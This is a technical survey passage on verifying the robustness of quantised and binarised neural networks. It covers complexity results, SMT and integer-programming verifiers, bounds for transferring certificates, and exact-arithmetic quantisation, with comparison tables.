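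Quantised networks with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. Zhang and colleagues included the rounding in training, which produces more accurate quantised networks than rounding afterwards. Accuracy was similar at every bit width they tried, but robustness improved greatly with more bits.

### How hard is exact verification?

Verifying a ReLU network over rational numbers is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-hard when the network computes with a limited number of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

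Their result concerns properties written in a bit-vector logic, which can combine whole words bit by bit with AND, OR and NOT and test whether two words are equal. The proof encodes logical formulas that contain "for every" and "there is". Consider the formula "for every p there is a q that differs from p", where p and q are 0 or 1. A two-bit word can list the values of a variable in the two cases p = 0 and p = 1:

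- The word for p is always 01.
- The network's input chooses the word for q, and choosing 10 makes q differ from p in both cases.
- The specification compares the two words bit by bit and requires the result to be 11.

The formula is true because such an input exists. In the formula "there is a q that differs from every p", q cannot depend on p, so its word must be 00 or 11. Neither word differs from 01 in both positions, so this formula is false.

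With k universally quantified variables, each word needs 2ᵏ bits, one for each combination of values. The description of the problem stays short, because writing 2ᵏ in binary takes only k + 1 digits. For 30 such variables, the network would compute with words of over a billion bits.

Henzinger and colleagues say the extra hardness comes from the quantised network, because checking whether the specification alone can be satisfied is in NP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the specification language. Their results separate the two influences:

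| Arithmetic | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Precision already fixed in the network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed point, bit width given as part of the problem | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating point, precision given, exponent width constant | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating point, both widths given | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

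If the precision is already fixed, a counterexample is short and can be checked easily by running the network on it and testing the output. The problem is therefore in NP for both kinds of specification. The PSPACE-hardness result needs both a bit-vector specification and a bit width given in binary. Alsmann and colleagues are right about local robustness, which compares scores and needs only linear constraints. Verifying the local robustness of an 8-bit network is in the same complexity class as verifying that of its real-number original.

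The exact complexity is still open for general floating point with a bit-vector specification. In fixed point, a program can check a sum one binary column at a time from the right, storing only the carry, and Alsmann and colleagues use this to show that polynomial memory is enough. Floating-point numbers must first be aligned by their exponents, so the program may have to store all the bits in between, and their number can be exponential in the size of the problem's description. Alsmann and colleagues leave open whether a better method can avoid this or the problem is harder than PSPACE. Their upper bound is NEXPTIME, which allows exponential time to check a proposed solution. The question does not affect float32 or bfloat16, whose widths are fixed.

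### Exact verifiers

Two problems in the same complexity class can differ greatly in how hard they are to solve in practice. A ReLU has two linear pieces, and linear programming handles each piece well. A quantised ReLU is a step function with one flat step for each output value, so an 8-bit unit has up to 256 pieces. Henzinger and colleagues give this as the reason methods based on linear programming become extremely slow on quantised networks.

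Giacobbe and colleagues instead translate the network into a formula about bits and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula. The formula represents every multiplication, shift and clamp exactly. The solver's running time depends heavily on how the formula groups long sums. With terms added from left to right, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image at 6 bits and could not finish at any higher width within 16 hours. When they split each sum repeatedly into halves, the median fell to 18 minutes at 6 bits, and Boolector finished at every width, with a median of almost 9 hours at 10 bits. The regrouping is valid only because the result of an integer sum does not depend on how its terms are grouped. In floating point, regrouping can change the result, so the solver would be verifying a different program.

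Henzinger and colleagues made this approach much faster. Their verifier first computes an interval for every unit, then removes the branches of the clamp that no input in the ball can reach. It also stores each value in as few bits as its interval allows and reuses multiplications, for example by shifting 3x one place to get 6x. They compared it with the earlier method on a 6-bit MNIST network:

| Radius | Images checked | Solved by earlier method | Solved with the improvements |
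|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |

Most of the gain comes from the intervals. The full verifier solved 318 instances, compared with 316 when it did not reuse multiplications and 107 when it did not use the intervals.

QVIP, Zhang and colleagues' tool, uses integer linear programming, in which all variables are whole numbers and all constraints are linear. Rounding a to an integer y can be written as a − ½ ≤ y ≤ a + ½, which has only one solution except at ties. Extra 0-or-1 variables encode whether the clamp applies, and the number of constraints is at most four times the number of neurons. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST networks with 858 to 894 neurons and 4 to 10 bits, QVIP was about 100 times faster than the verifier of Henzinger and colleagues. It could handle radii of up to 30 grey levels, or about 0.12 when pixel values are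 scaled to between 0 and 1.

The encoding is sound and complete, but QVIP passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that computes in float64. Zombori and colleagues made MIPVerify give wrong answers through the same solver, so an exact encoding of the network does not guarantee a correct answer. Small integer weights make such failures less likely because the solver has no huge constants to cancel. A bit-level SMT solver avoids the problem because it does no rounded arithmetic.

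### Binarised networks

In a network with one bit per value, weights and activations are +1 or −1, and a unit's output depends only on whether enough of its inputs agree with its weights. This condition can be written as a Boolean formula, so a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver can decide robustness without arithmetic on fractions. Narodytska and colleagues introduced this translation, and Cheng and colleagues shortened the formulas by encoding additions shared by several units only once.

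Zhang and colleagues describe work by Baluta and colleagues that estimates how many inputs violate a property, instead of only checking whether one exists. Other methods turn the network into a decision diagram, a compressed flowchart of yes-or-no tests, in which such inputs are easy to count.

Binarised networks are still hard to verify with tools built for real-number networks. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, proved no properties of the binarised traffic-sign classifiers in the 2026 competition. Henzinger and colleagues say that binarised networks are not very common in practice.

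### Carrying a certificate through quantisation

Verifying each quantised version from scratch takes a long time, so another approach starts from a proof about the original network. The proof carries over to a quantised version if every margin of the original network stays above E throughout the ball, where E is the most by which quantisation can change a margin. Murray's rounding allowance works the same way, but here E has to cover much larger errors.

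*QEBVerif* (2022) and Debbas and colleagues compute bounds of this kind for each score. Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes, as DeepZ does. A zonotope cannot represent a step function exactly, so they enclose rounding and clamping together between two parallel lines. Where clamping has no effect, the lines lie half a unit above and below the unrounded value. They also developed a slower version that adds constraints to exclude impossible outputs.

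They tested both versions on ten networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with five inputs, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. A radius of 3 corresponds to ε = 3/256. The figures are the average width of the interval that encloses the error in a score, so smaller is better:

| Radius | Plain zonotopes | Zonotopes with constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
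| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The plain version takes about 2 milliseconds, while the other two average around half a second. QEBVerif can also tighten its bounds with integer programming, but that step takes much longer and is not included in this comparison.

The large values mostly reflect looseness in the analysis rather than quantisation error. At radius 19, both zonotope bounds differ by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although the true error should shrink as the number of bits grows. Debbas and colleagues analyse the original and quantised networks separately and subtract the results, which combines extremes that no single input produces, as interval arithmetic did for the scores of A and B. Sharing the input variables between the two analyses hardly changed the average,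 so the enclosures for the activations probably cause most of the looseness. Bounds this wide could transfer a certificate only if the margins were very large.

Other methods work directly with the label, since local robustness depends only on that. *CEG4N* (2022) finds the smallest bit width for each layer that preserves the label on a list of known problem inputs, then uses a verifier to check whether the quantised network agrees with the original everywhere in the region of interest. If it does not, *CEG4N* adds the verifier's counterexample to the list and repeats the search. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) also looks for the minimum precision that keeps the winning class ahead, without bounding the change in the scores.

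Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, report a quantisation mechanism that guarantees the same classifications as the floating-point network and reduces computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. They describe this as the first formal guarantee that a quantised network classifies consistently. A second mechanism reduces computation by a factor of 4.1 and agrees almost perfectly with the floating-point network.

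If two networks classify every input in a ball the same way, either both are locally robust there or neither is. A guarantee that a quantised network agrees with its floating-point original throughout the ball would therefore carry a robustness certificate over for the same ball. A certificate for the real-number network would first have to be shown to hold for the floating-point one, for example by allowing for rounding error.

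### Quantising until the error cannot matter

Jia and Rinard propose using quantisation to get exact results from floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, then every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Let E be a bound on the error in the computed sum. If s₀s₁ > 2E, the computed sum is closer to the correct multiple than to any other, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error.

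In the 8-bit neuron above, the exact total is 7,390 units. A fast convolution routine that returned 7,390.3 would not change the result, because the program would round the total to 7,390 before rescaling. Any library, order of addition or GPU whose error stays below half a unit would therefore give the same label. The bound E can be loose, so the developer need not know exactly how the library works.

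A plain sum of products may not need the correction. Float32 represents every integer up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million, so it adds integers exactly as long as no partial sum exceeds that limit. With 784 inputs, 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations, a sum can reach 25.6 million, and the worst-case error is too large for the method. With 7-bit weights the maximum is 12.8 million, so float32 returns the exact sum whatever the order of addition.

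Rescaling still rounds, so the resulting quantised network needs its own robustness proof. Jia and Rinard regard binarised networks as the extreme case of this approach. They note that there is much less research on training and verifying quantised networks than real-number networks.
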